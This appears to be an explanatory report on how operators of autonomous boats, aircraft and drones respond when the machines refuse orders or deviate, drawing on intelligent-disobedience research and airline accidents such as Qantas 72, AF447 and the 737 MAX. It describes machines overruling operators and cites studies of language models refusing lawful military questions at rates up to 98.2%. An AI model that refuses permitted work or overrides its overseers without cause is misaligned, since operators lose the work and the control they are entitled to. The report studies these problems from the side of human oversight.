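# How operators should respond when an autonomous system refuses or deviates mid-mission

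## What does it mean for an autonomous system to refuse or deviate?

Autonomous boats, aircraft and ground robots carry out stretches of a mission with nobody steering them. A person supervises, usually from a control station on shore or aboard another vehicle, and sometimes finds that the machine has not carried out an order or has done something nobody ordered. The supervisor must then decide whether to override the machine, often within seconds and without knowing why it acted as it did.

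Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat receives an order to pass through a narrow channel. Partway in, it stops and reports an obstacle. Its operator checks the camera and the chart and sees open water. The boat's sonar may have detected a net or a half-sunk container just below the surface, where the camera cannot see it, or there may be nothing there. The mission has a deadline, and a boat sitting still in a channel is a hazard to other traffic and an easy target.

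The *operator* is the person who supervises an autonomous system during a mission and can intervene in it. The boat's action was a *refusal* because it received an order and did not carry it out. The term implies nothing about motive. A refusal may come from a rule, from a judgement the software made on the spot, or from a *fail-safe*, which is a preset action, such as stopping or returning home, that the system takes when something is wrong. If the boat had instead swung into a side channel that nobody had mentioned, that would have been a *deviation*, which is something the operator neither ordered nor expected. Researchers call the experience of discovering a deviation an automation surprise. *Departure* covers both refusals and deviations, which is useful because a single event can be both, as when a boat ordered to continue stops unexpectedly.

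An operator who lets the system's choice stand shows *deference*. An *override* replaces that choice through a new order, manual control or a stop. Whichever response the operator chooses, the departure is *warranted* if a fully informed operator would have approved it and unwarranted if not. Real operators are never fully informed, so they rely on trust, which should be *calibrated* to how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An operator judging the boat's stop in the channel, for example, needs to know how often its obstacle detector is right between steep banks, but may know only that it is right nine times in ten on open water.

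A *mode* is a state of the system that determines how it interprets a given input. Pushing a throttle lever may mean "go faster" in one mode and "keep this distance from the bank" in another. Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode is active. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses a broader term, "operating state", for any variable that reflects the status of the system, and calls for extra testing whenever a software change creates a new operating state.

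### Supervising instead of steering

The patrol boat's operator practises supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The work usually consists of planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from what happened. On a quiet mission, the operator spends most of the time monitoring. When the boat deviates, the operator must diagnose the problem and intervene at once, and may have to intervene before finding the cause.

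When a human is *in the loop*, they approve each consequential action before it happens. When a human is *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pairs these phrases with two Pentagon categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The same hardware can fit either category. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop because the drone can run the entire mission cycle alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on whether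 to attack. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The supervision arrangement affects how operators find out about a refusal or deviation. An operator who approves every action will probably notice a refusal, because the action they just approved does not happen. If the operator only monitors the system, its choices go ahead unless someone notices and objects, so a deviation can continue for some time before anyone knows that a decision is needed.

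In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships. Crew who manage such a ship, on board or remotely, should be able to interpret its outputs, verify decisions that the system initiated, and intervene or override, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* states that the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. Verification would be hard for the patrol boat's operator, who has no means of confirming the obstacle. The code does not apply to warships, as the NUS Centre for International Law notes in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, and the Pentagon's directive excludes unarmed platforms, so an unarmed naval patrol boat could fall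 outside both.

### Why systems depart from their orders

An autonomous system may refuse a task because it cannot do it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that cannot fetch a sandwich because its battery is flat. A system may also refuse because of a limit that its designers set to protect the machine or the people near it. In the same paper, a robot taxi refuses to leave the road because the ground would damage the vehicle, although the passenger would be safe. Official policy can also set such limits, as in the Pentagon's directive, which requires a weapon system to break off an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended.

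A fail-safe can make a system deviate even when its orders are unobjectionable. For example, a boat that loses its radio link for half a minute may turn for home in the middle of a task it was performing well.

Researchers have been most interested in refusals and deviations caused by new information. Guide dogs, for example, are trained to stay put if their handler tells them to go forward when a car is coming. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which a human proposes an action and an assistant that knows more about the hazards can override it. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) gives the example of a teleoperated robot that detects an obstacle its operator is unaware of. The most favorable explanation for the patrol boat's stop is that it also had information its operator lacked.

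Orders can also conflict with rules and duties. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a taxi that will not make an illegal U-turn on an empty street, and a nurse robot that sets aside one patient's request for a glass of water because another is going into cardiac arrest.

In other departures, the machine works as designed but is in the wrong mode. The patrol boat's operator may think the boat is in transit mode when it is still in survey mode, where it halts at every sonar contact. The same kind of mistake can make obedience dangerous. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz imagine a distracted owner who tells a robot to pour the olive oil, believing it has reached the dining table. The robot is still beside the stove, and pouring the oil starts a fire.

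With a sensor or software fault, the sonar picks up an echo from the bank and the software classes it as a solid object. With jamming or deception, an enemy causes the error. For instance, false satellite-navigation signals can make the boat's software calculate that the boat is about to run aground.

Language models, which armed forces are exploring for planning and intelligence work, add another cause of refusal. A model may decline a lawful request because the wording resembles something its developers trained it to turn down. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. But the refusals clustered on awkward topics, such as when troops may open fire, and terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger them. By contrast,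 *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports outright refusal rates of up to 98.2% on questions written by US Army and special forces veterans.

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Johns and colleagues screened theirs for violent content to avoid triggering crude filters, and a multiple-choice item about doctrine requires a model to provide much less than a soldier's open question about weapons does. They also counted any output that did not match one of the answer letters as a refusal, so their count does not distinguish garbled answers from principled refusals.

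### The same screen for different reasons

An operator at the control station has much the same problem. The speed readout is at zero, the track has stopped growing, and a line of text mentions an obstacle. The cause could be a real net, a false echo, an enemy decoy in the channel, or a survey mode that nobody switched off. A false position fix produces nearly the same screen, with "shallow water" in place of "obstacle". The text is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software generated it using the sensors that are in doubt.

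A machine may attempt a task and fail without being able to give a reason, as Slavkovik and colleagues observe. Deception can also look like a malfunction. In Briggs and Scheutz's *Scientific American* article, a disgruntled employee tricks a factory robot into wreaking havoc and makes it look as if the robot had malfunctioned. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside coding errors, malfunctions and human error as causes of "failure", which it defines to include a *perceived* loss of function as well as an actual one. Under that definition, a boat that rightly stops for a net but cannot show the net to anyone has arguably failed until someone finds it.

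To tell the causes apart, the operator needs evidence independent of whatever produced the stop, such as a reading from a different type of sensor, a report from another vessel, the mode display, or a log showing whether the radio link dropped just beforehand.

### Five tests for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out to build a robot that could turn down an order and give the right reason for it. They borrowed from linguistics the notion of felicity conditions, the circumstances that must hold before a listener can properly take up a request, and listed five for a robot with an order to do X:

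1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X, now and normally?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X for this person?
5. Normative permissibility: would X violate any principle?

For the patrol boat, these become five questions: can its software handle a channel this narrow, does the engine run, does another task come first, does the person at the console have authority over the boat, and would continuing break a safety rule?

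The program does not run down the list in that order. It checks that the sentence is an order, then that the robot has a plan or script for it. Role and permissibility come next, together, in a single rule:

$$obl(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \neg per(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \Rightarrow goal(\alpha,\varphi)$$

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. A supervisor's wish is enough to create an obligation for ordinary goals, but some goals require an administrator. The robot has permission to leave a goal undone whenever the goal is unsafe, meaning that it might harm any agent, including the robot itself. Finally, the robot checks whether a goal it has adopted has failed, which is how it discovers some physical obstacles after attempting the goal.

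In the demonstration, a person ordered a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot accepted the goal and started its walking script, which switched on the sonar, found no surface ahead, and reported failure. The robot replied that it could not go on because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the goal never reached the script, because the missing support was now a stored fact and the safety rule applied. The robot replied that the action was unsafe. The same table edge had led to one refusal through a failed attempt and another through a rule. The person then promised to catch the robot and gave the order again, and the robot walked off the table.

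The work is neat but modest. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations by hand for each kind of case, and when a failure came without a reason, the program said only "Sorry, I cannot do that", which would not tell the patrol boat's operator why it had refused. Slavkovik and colleagues complain that the process does not account for orders that interfere with the machine's own schedule. The third test covers such orders in principle, but the program barely implements it. The robot also had no way to check the promise, so a malicious person could have persuaded it to walk off the table.

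Still, it can be useful for a machine to accept correction from a person. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, describes a companion demonstration with a wall that the human knows is not solid. The robot's sensors work, but it reaches the wrong conclusion because it lacks a fact that the person knows. The patrol boat could be in the same position if the obstacle is a mat of floating weed that the operator remembers from the morning's patrol.

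### Disobedience and mere non-conformity

Researchers have several names for machines that turn down orders. Aha and Coman (2017) call them "rebel agents" and include machines that merely object to a goal. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, want a stricter vocabulary. They argue that true disobedience presupposes some understanding of the instruction, and that confusing it with behaviour that simply fails to conform is potentially hazardous. For example, a boat with a seized gearbox has not disobeyed, and an operator who thinks it is being cautious will wait for an explanation that never comes. The distinction is sound, but it depends on what happened inside the machine, and operators can see only the machine's conduct on their screens. This is a good reason to let "refusal" cover both true disobedience and simple failure to conform.

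Mirsky sorts disobedience by how much independence the machine has to begin with.

| Level | What the system does on its own | Mirsky's example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Repeats a fixed routine | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor; the disobedience is only apparent |
| L1, support | Assists with actions a person performs | A grammar checker corrects a critical error after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
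| L2, occasional autonomy | Handles well-defined sub-tasks | A robotic vacuum refuses to go on cleaning when a small animal is in its path |
| L3, limited autonomy | Runs itself in some conditions and can hand control back | A surgical robot detects unexpected bleeding and pauses a human operator's suturing |
| L4, full autonomy under constraints | Runs itself continuously, though a person can override it | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
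| L5, full autonomy | Runs itself in all conditions | A digital farm manager switches to a crop outside its mission |

The patrol boat's stop belongs at L2, like the guide dog's refusal to cross. At L3 the machine temporarily takes control from a person, which changes the operator's position more. Mirsky cites underwater, ground and aerial vehicles that can already do this. At L4 the machine breaks a limit that someone placed on it, which would look like a deviation from the control station. The scale is not entirely consistent, because L1 gives the user the final decision, but its example has the software overrule the user. Mirsky also proposes starting from the assumption that the machine and human fully agree about the mission, which an enemy with a transmitter can make false.

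### What the operator can do

The operator of the stopped boat has six options. Accepting the boat's decision means deferring to it, while redirecting the boat, taking manual control or aborting means overriding it. Asking or holding postpones the choice between deferring and overriding.

| Option | Time | Communication link | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the stop | None to act, though the mission clock runs | None | Grounds to think the boat is safe where it lies |
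| Ask for a reason or a picture | Seconds to minutes, during which the boat must stay safe | Two-way, with room for images if words will not do | A question that the system can answer |
| Hold position and wait | Little to order; the wait may be long | One short command, and status reports back | Current, traffic and threats at that spot |
| Redirect to another route or task | Enough to plan the alternative | One short command and a confirmation | Where the hazard is not, and which mode will interpret the order |
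| Take manual control | Enough to grasp the scene, then constant attention | Continuous, two-way, with little delay | A live view, speed, heading and mode |
| Abort the mission | Least of all to order | One command | What "abort" makes the boat do from where it is now |

A boat can easily hold its position in slack water, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and has to circle, burning fuel. Manual control demands the most from the operator, the link and the sensors, though it can look like the safest choice. If an operator takes the helm over a link with a two-second delay, in a channel where the camera shows nothing, a person who cannot see obstacles replaces a machine that may be wrong about one. A preset abort can also create a new hazard if it sends the boat home along its outbound route and another vessel has since anchored there.

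Not every design leaves all six options open, and Slavkovik and colleagues would rule out some overrides altogether, such as those that endanger bystanders. The communications link can limit the options further. A weak link may still carry "hold" or "abort" when it can no longer carry video. If the link fails completely, the operator can only accept what the boat does as it follows the fail-safe chosen before it left harbour.

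## What have airline cockpits taught about automation that surprises its crew?

Airline pilots have supervised highly automated aircraft since the 1980s and have left an unusually full record of what happens when a machine does something unexpected. A modern airliner's computers can control nearly all of a flight. The pilots set targets, such as an altitude or a heading, and then watch. They sit inside the vehicle, can feel it move, and usually work in pairs, so they would probably notice more than the patrol boat's lone operator on shore.

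Crews in early computerised cockpits asked three questions that became well known among researchers: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? In the 1990s Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied the automation surprises that prompt such questions. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, summarise the pattern from this research. The automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew has gaps in its *mental model* (its working idea of how the automation behaves), and the cockpit gives weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next.

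Any one of these conditions may do little harm on its own. A pilot who remembers programming a turn is not surprised when the autopilot begins it. Trouble starts when the conditions combine, as when the autopilot changes mode by itself, the pilot does not know that the new mode ignores certain inputs, and the only sign of the change is a few letters on a display. The crew then discovers the problem from what the aircraft does, such as continuing a climb that should have stopped, and by then the consequences may already be serious.

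### How often pilots are surprised

Most surprises end harmlessly. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three surprises a year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into a state that the crew did not want, and only one caused damage. In one typical case, a pilot programmed a new approach while still flying the old one, and the aircraft could turn back towards the starting point. The pilot knew why it happened but was still briefly surprised.

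De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot experienced a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes, and on duty periods longer than eight hours. The estimates rest on volunteers' memories, so they leave out surprises that pilots never noticed.

It is easier to know that automation can behave unexpectedly than to know why. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to suggest possible causes for events in which working automation had done something unexpected. Each pilot read written descriptions of three of the five events, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

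| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam marking the runway's centreline, then tried to rejoin it from the other side | The turn was too sharp for the rules that the autopilot follows | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a new, lower altitude | It had already entered a mode for capturing the earlier altitude, which does not respond to new inputs | 49% |
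| Ignored a command to turn just after take-off | The autopilot holds the runway's direction until it reaches a certain height | 48% |
| Kept its heading after the pilot entered a change of runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, and the computer held the last good heading | 29% |
| Missed the required altitudes on a programmed descent | The result depended on calculations of position, speed and energy that the pilot could not see | 21% |

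The share of pilots who succeeded ranged from 21% to 83% across the events. The paper's abstract gives 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are the numbers of pilots who succeeded on two of the events.

Pilots did best on the radio-beam event, where someone flying by hand would face the same problem. They did worse on the altitude and take-off events, which are both refusals and have no equivalent in manual flight. On most aircraft, pilots can't see or adjust the height at which the autopilot starts accepting turns after take-off.

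In Mauro and colleagues' sample, neither rank nor flight hours predicted who could explain the events, even though the captains had flown more than four times as many hours as the first officers. This seems to conflict with de Boer and Hurts's finding that experienced pilots have fewer surprises. One explanation is that years of flying teach pilots to expect a behaviour without teaching them its cause. That would prevent surprises until the same rule produced a different result in unfamiliar conditions. A written test also removes the instruments and the time pressure, so it measures pilots' knowledge better than their ability to work things out in flight.

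### Inattention or misunderstanding?

Automation may surprise pilots because they stopped checking it, or because it did something that made no sense given what they believed about it. De Boer and Dekker compared two models, one based on each explanation.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed the attention model in 2010. In this model, a pilot who trusts the automation too much becomes complacent, stops looking for evidence that it is wrong, and loses track of the situation. Each uneventful flight makes the complacency worse. The model compares people with an ideal way of dividing attention, so a surprise counts as a failure to meet that standard.

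Amy Rankin and colleagues published the rival model in 2016. It treats surprise as part of *sensemaking*, the continuous effort to fit what one sees to what one expects. Pilots interpret their instruments through a "frame", such as "we are in a normal descent". They may overlook signs that do not fit until the mismatch becomes too large, and then they must question the frame and build another. The model treats the crew and the aircraft as one system, and a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between them.

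De Boer and Dekker used answers from the same Dutch survey to test three points on which they thought the models disagreed. After a surprise, 59% of pilots said their trust had not changed and only 9% reported a loss above the midpoint of the scale, whereas De Boer and Dekker had expected a sharp loss under the attention model. On the second point, 89% of pilots said they had noticed the problem themselves, although the researchers had expected alarms and colleagues to play a large part in correcting a complacent pilot's false belief. The third point was what pilots would blame, which the researchers expected to be overtrust and poor awareness under the attention model and lack of knowledge under the sensemaking model.

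The answers about causes are harder to interpret. Pilots could choose several causes, and they cited "system malfunction" for 63% of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this as misunderstanding, arguing that certified aircraft systems rarely break and that pilots use the word for any behaviour they cannot explain. This is plausible, but nobody checked the individual events. The paper also counts causes inconsistently. It reports malfunctions as a share of the 180 surprises, but overtrust (12%) and poor awareness (8%) as shares of all 315 reasons that pilots gave. As shares of surprises, these two are 21% and 14%. Lack of knowledge is reported at 19%, and if that is also a share of surprises, overtrust was about as common.

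The question about discovery favours sensemaking because the survey asked pilots to remember the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" People who exclaim this have usually just noticed the problem themselves. A complacent pilot who missed the event would have nothing to report. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports have limits and that pilots may prefer to remember having solved a problem. Their data support the narrower conclusion that the surprises pilots notice often involve a poor understanding of the system and seldom destroy trust in it, but the data reveal little about how often pilots fail to look.

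The two models call for different remedies. If attention is the problem, an airline can train pilots to resist complacency, add alerts, and have the second pilot check the first. If sensemaking is the problem, more vigilance will not help a crew that misreads a display it is already watching. Designers need to make the automation easier to understand, and crews need practice with ambiguous and conflicting information. Mauro and colleagues suggest that pilots learn four things about every mode: what it controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. The patrol boat's operator needs the same knowledge about survey mode. But someone who watches an empty channel from shore for hours may also stop looking, so the attention model could matter more for the patrol boat than it did in the Dutch survey.

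### Startle and surprise

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, distinguish "startle" from "surprise", terms pilots often use interchangeably. Startle is a largely physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. It causes a burst of stress that can disrupt thinking and movement, and even an alarm test that everyone knew about can trigger it. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. An altitude that drifts slowly away from its target can surprise a pilot without startling anyone. A surprised person has to find a new explanation before acting sensibly, which takes effort and becomes harder under stress.

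Landman and colleagues measured the effect of surprise by putting 20 airline pilots through the same *stall* twice in a moving simulator. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the *angle of attack*, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. The pilot must lower the nose to recover. All the pilots received a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised eight recoveries beforehand.

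In one condition, the pilots knew that a stall would occur when they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed the stall exercises were over and that they would now be judging illusions of movement. About five seconds before the landmark, an experimenter asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. The simulator then produced a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and secretly adjusted the aircraft's trim to raise the nose. Half the pilots flew the surprise condition first.

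| Step in the recovery | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose first | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots completed fewer steps correctly when the stall surprised them than when they expected it, and none completed more. The average first response took 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0, although some of that delay must come from looking away. Pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 and their startle at only 4.3. Their anxiety and heart rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. One pilot described having the wrong mental image of the task and having to switch.

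All the pilots recovered safely, and the surprise made them lose, on average, less than 200 feet more altitude. Many also missed steps in the expected stall, so the short practice session had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that fully trained pilots might cope better. The experiment used a sudden wind rather than a deviation by the automation, but it still found that people can know a procedure, practise it within the hour, and start it wrongly because they thought they were doing something else.

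### Qantas 72: the computers lower the nose

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. At 04:40:26 Universal Time, one of the three units that supply the aircraft with its airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and orientation began sending bursts of false data. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain took manual control. Fault messages began appearing within another five seconds, along with warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast.

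The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were jumping around, but the first officer's and the standby readings were steady. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found that the captain therefore flew by the steady instruments. The crew tried the second autopilot, and the captain disconnected it after 15 seconds. The screen listed many faults, but none called for urgent action or suggested a problem with the flight controls.

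At 04:42:27 the nose dropped sharply, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, the small control lever beside the seat, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally and the captain recovered, but the aircraft had lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The movement threw people against the cabin ceiling, and at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

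The A330's flight control computers move its control surfaces in response to electrical signals from the sidesticks. They also keep the aircraft within safe limits, and they had lowered the nose because of false angle-of-attack readings. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how one bad unit among three could cause this. The computers normally averaged the readings from the first two units. If either reading differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single false spike but could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The weakness had caused no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on this type and its sister model.

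The crew worked through the instructions on the fault display. They changed the source of the captain's attitude data and switched one of the three flight control computers off and on again. At 04:45:08, while they were still working, the nose dropped again. The captain pulled back, and again the aircraft did not respond for at least two seconds. This time it lost 400 feet.

By now the messages were scrolling too fast for the crew to use. The crew could not silence the alarms, which they described as a serious distraction. The captain disconnected the automatic throttle and flew by hand, using the standby instruments, for the rest of the flight. Concerned that the aircraft might dive again, the crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. At 04:56 they telephoned the airline's maintenance engineers by satellite. At 05:10 the engineers noticed that the messages all involved the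 faulty data unit, but they recommended no action. They later suggested switching off a flight control computer. The crew did so at 05:20, but it had no effect on the warnings. The aircraft landed at 05:32.

The pilots could override the autopilot and the throttle, but not the pitch-down while it lasted, because their sidestick commands went through the computers causing it. The most useful override would have been to shut down the faulty data unit, which kept malfunctioning until it lost power. But the display had reported a fault only in the part of the unit that measures motion and orientation, not in the part that supplied the false angle of attack. According to the ATSB, the manufacturer issued a procedure after the accident for switching off both parts and then the whole unit. Three pilots and a team on the ground had not found that solution in 50 minutes. The ATSB nevertheless judged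 the crew's response timely and appropriate, and their caution about what the aircraft might do next made sense even without a diagnosis.

### Air France 447: the automation hands back control

The crew of Air France flight 447 faced almost the reverse problem. The A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. A few minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, so the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended.

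| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic throttle. The pilot in the right seat takes control and raises the nose. A stall warning sounds briefly twice. |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds, and soon begins reading out fault messages. |
| 02:10:36 | The speed on the left display becomes correct again. The aircraft is climbing above 37,000 feet, although the second pilot has asked the first to descend. |
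| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| 02:11:37 | The second pilot takes control without a clear handover. The first takes it back almost immediately. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds all the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
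| 02:14:28 | The recordings end. |

Everyone aboard died, although the aircraft was controllable when the autopilot disconnected and its engines and control surfaces responded to the pilots throughout. Within a minute of the disconnection, it had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly safely.

The pilots saw an alarm for the autopilot and a changing list of consequences, including the loss of automatic thrust and some flight protections. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they did not display this to the crew. Normal stall protection was gone, and the cockpit did not display the angle of attack. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The *flight director*, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one critical moment it pointed slightly upward while the stall warning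 sounded.

The stall warning became misleading. Below 60 knots of measured airspeed, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

The crew had full authority to override the automation. They could fly by hand, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed included switching off the flight director. They noticed the loss of speed information within about ten seconds but never called for that procedure. Investigators thought startle could explain the pilot's first hard pull on the sidestick, but could not easily explain why the pilot kept pulling. They considered other explanations, including overload, a wish to climb out of the clouds, and a belief that the aircraft was flying too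 fast. The crew probably never realised that they had lost three speed readings and little else.

Crews in earlier incidents had reacted in similar ways. Almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and pilots who lost their speed readings in cruise did not use the emergency manoeuvre. The co-pilots on this flight had trained for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, where they knew the scenario and saw none of the fault messages that appeared that night. The pilots in Landman's study missed steps they had just practised, which suggests how much the difference between a rehearsed scenario and an unexpected event can matter.

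The autopilot's disconnection was probably warranted, since it should not keep flying as if it had a reliable airspeed when it doesn't. But the handover left the pilots with less information about the problem than the computers had. A patrol boat that stops and gives control to its operator would create the same danger if it displayed "autonomy off" and a dozen secondary faults but didn't show that its position sensors disagreed.

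### The Boeing 737 MAX: the override that the designers assumed

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, automation kept repeating an action after the pilots had opposed it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’*.

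Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the new model handle like older 737s. When the angle of attack appeared too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a false reading could trigger it in normal flight. It could act again about five seconds after the pilot finished correcting it. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no mental model of it.

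Shortly after take-off on both flights, a control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The nose began to drop after the crew retracted the flaps. The pilots could see the trim wheels turning beside their knees, but these also turn in normal flight. They could override the movement by pulling on the column, trimming the nose up with electric switches, or cutting off power to the tail's trim motor with two switches between the seats.

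The Lion Air pilots trimmed the nose up more than 20 times, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down again. They did not use the cutoff switches, and the aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then reminded airlines of the cutoff procedure. The Ethiopian crew used the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the aircraft was flying fast with its tail badly out of position. The crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand to correct it. Later the electric trim came back on, and MCAS acted again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

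In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted trim movement, counter it with the column and electric trim, and cut off the motor if it continued. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column and conflicting readings that would accompany the fault in flight.

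The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both accident investigations, examined this gap in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman said the crews had faced many alarms at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA expected. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that FAA guidance had let manufacturers assume a pilot response without clear instructions to consider the effect of several alerts together. The NTSB emphasised that it was examining the evidence behind the assumption, not the pilots' actions, and asked the FAA for better ways to validate what designers expect pilots to do.

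The same problem would arise if the patrol boat's designers counted on its operator to overrule a false obstacle report. Showing the operator one false report with no other alerts would be a poor test, because a failed sonar might also trigger a collision alarm, stop the engine and change the mode. The operator would have to find the right override while all of that was happening.

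## What happened when military systems stopped obeying or acted unasked?

Investigators of the airline accidents had flight recorders and published their findings, but the public seldom gets comparable evidence about military drones. Knowledge of most of these incidents comes from a leaked follow-up report, anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, or a brief statement from a company or a navy press office. The US Air Force drone that reportedly attacked its own operator in a simulation, a famous story from 2023, existed only in a colonel's thought experiment.

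### The boats that idled

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise. The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's program for coordinating and directing many uncrewed vehicles at once. More than a dozen boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them stopped in the water among the other vessels. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the episode six months later, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reproduces the passage about it.

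The operators could see that the boats had stopped, but finding out why would have been harder. They could not redirect or recall boats that rejected inputs, so military personnel had to go out and fetch them. The personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning.

The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. But in a routine follow-up report, which the *Journal* saw, four sailors complained of continuous safety and security violations and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The two accounts may not conflict, because the Navy was describing how the exercise ended and the sailors were describing what could have happened.

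Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault that it said it had fixed before testing resumed, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company argued that such faults are best found at big integration events, which bring together systems that different teams built on different assumptions. It also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

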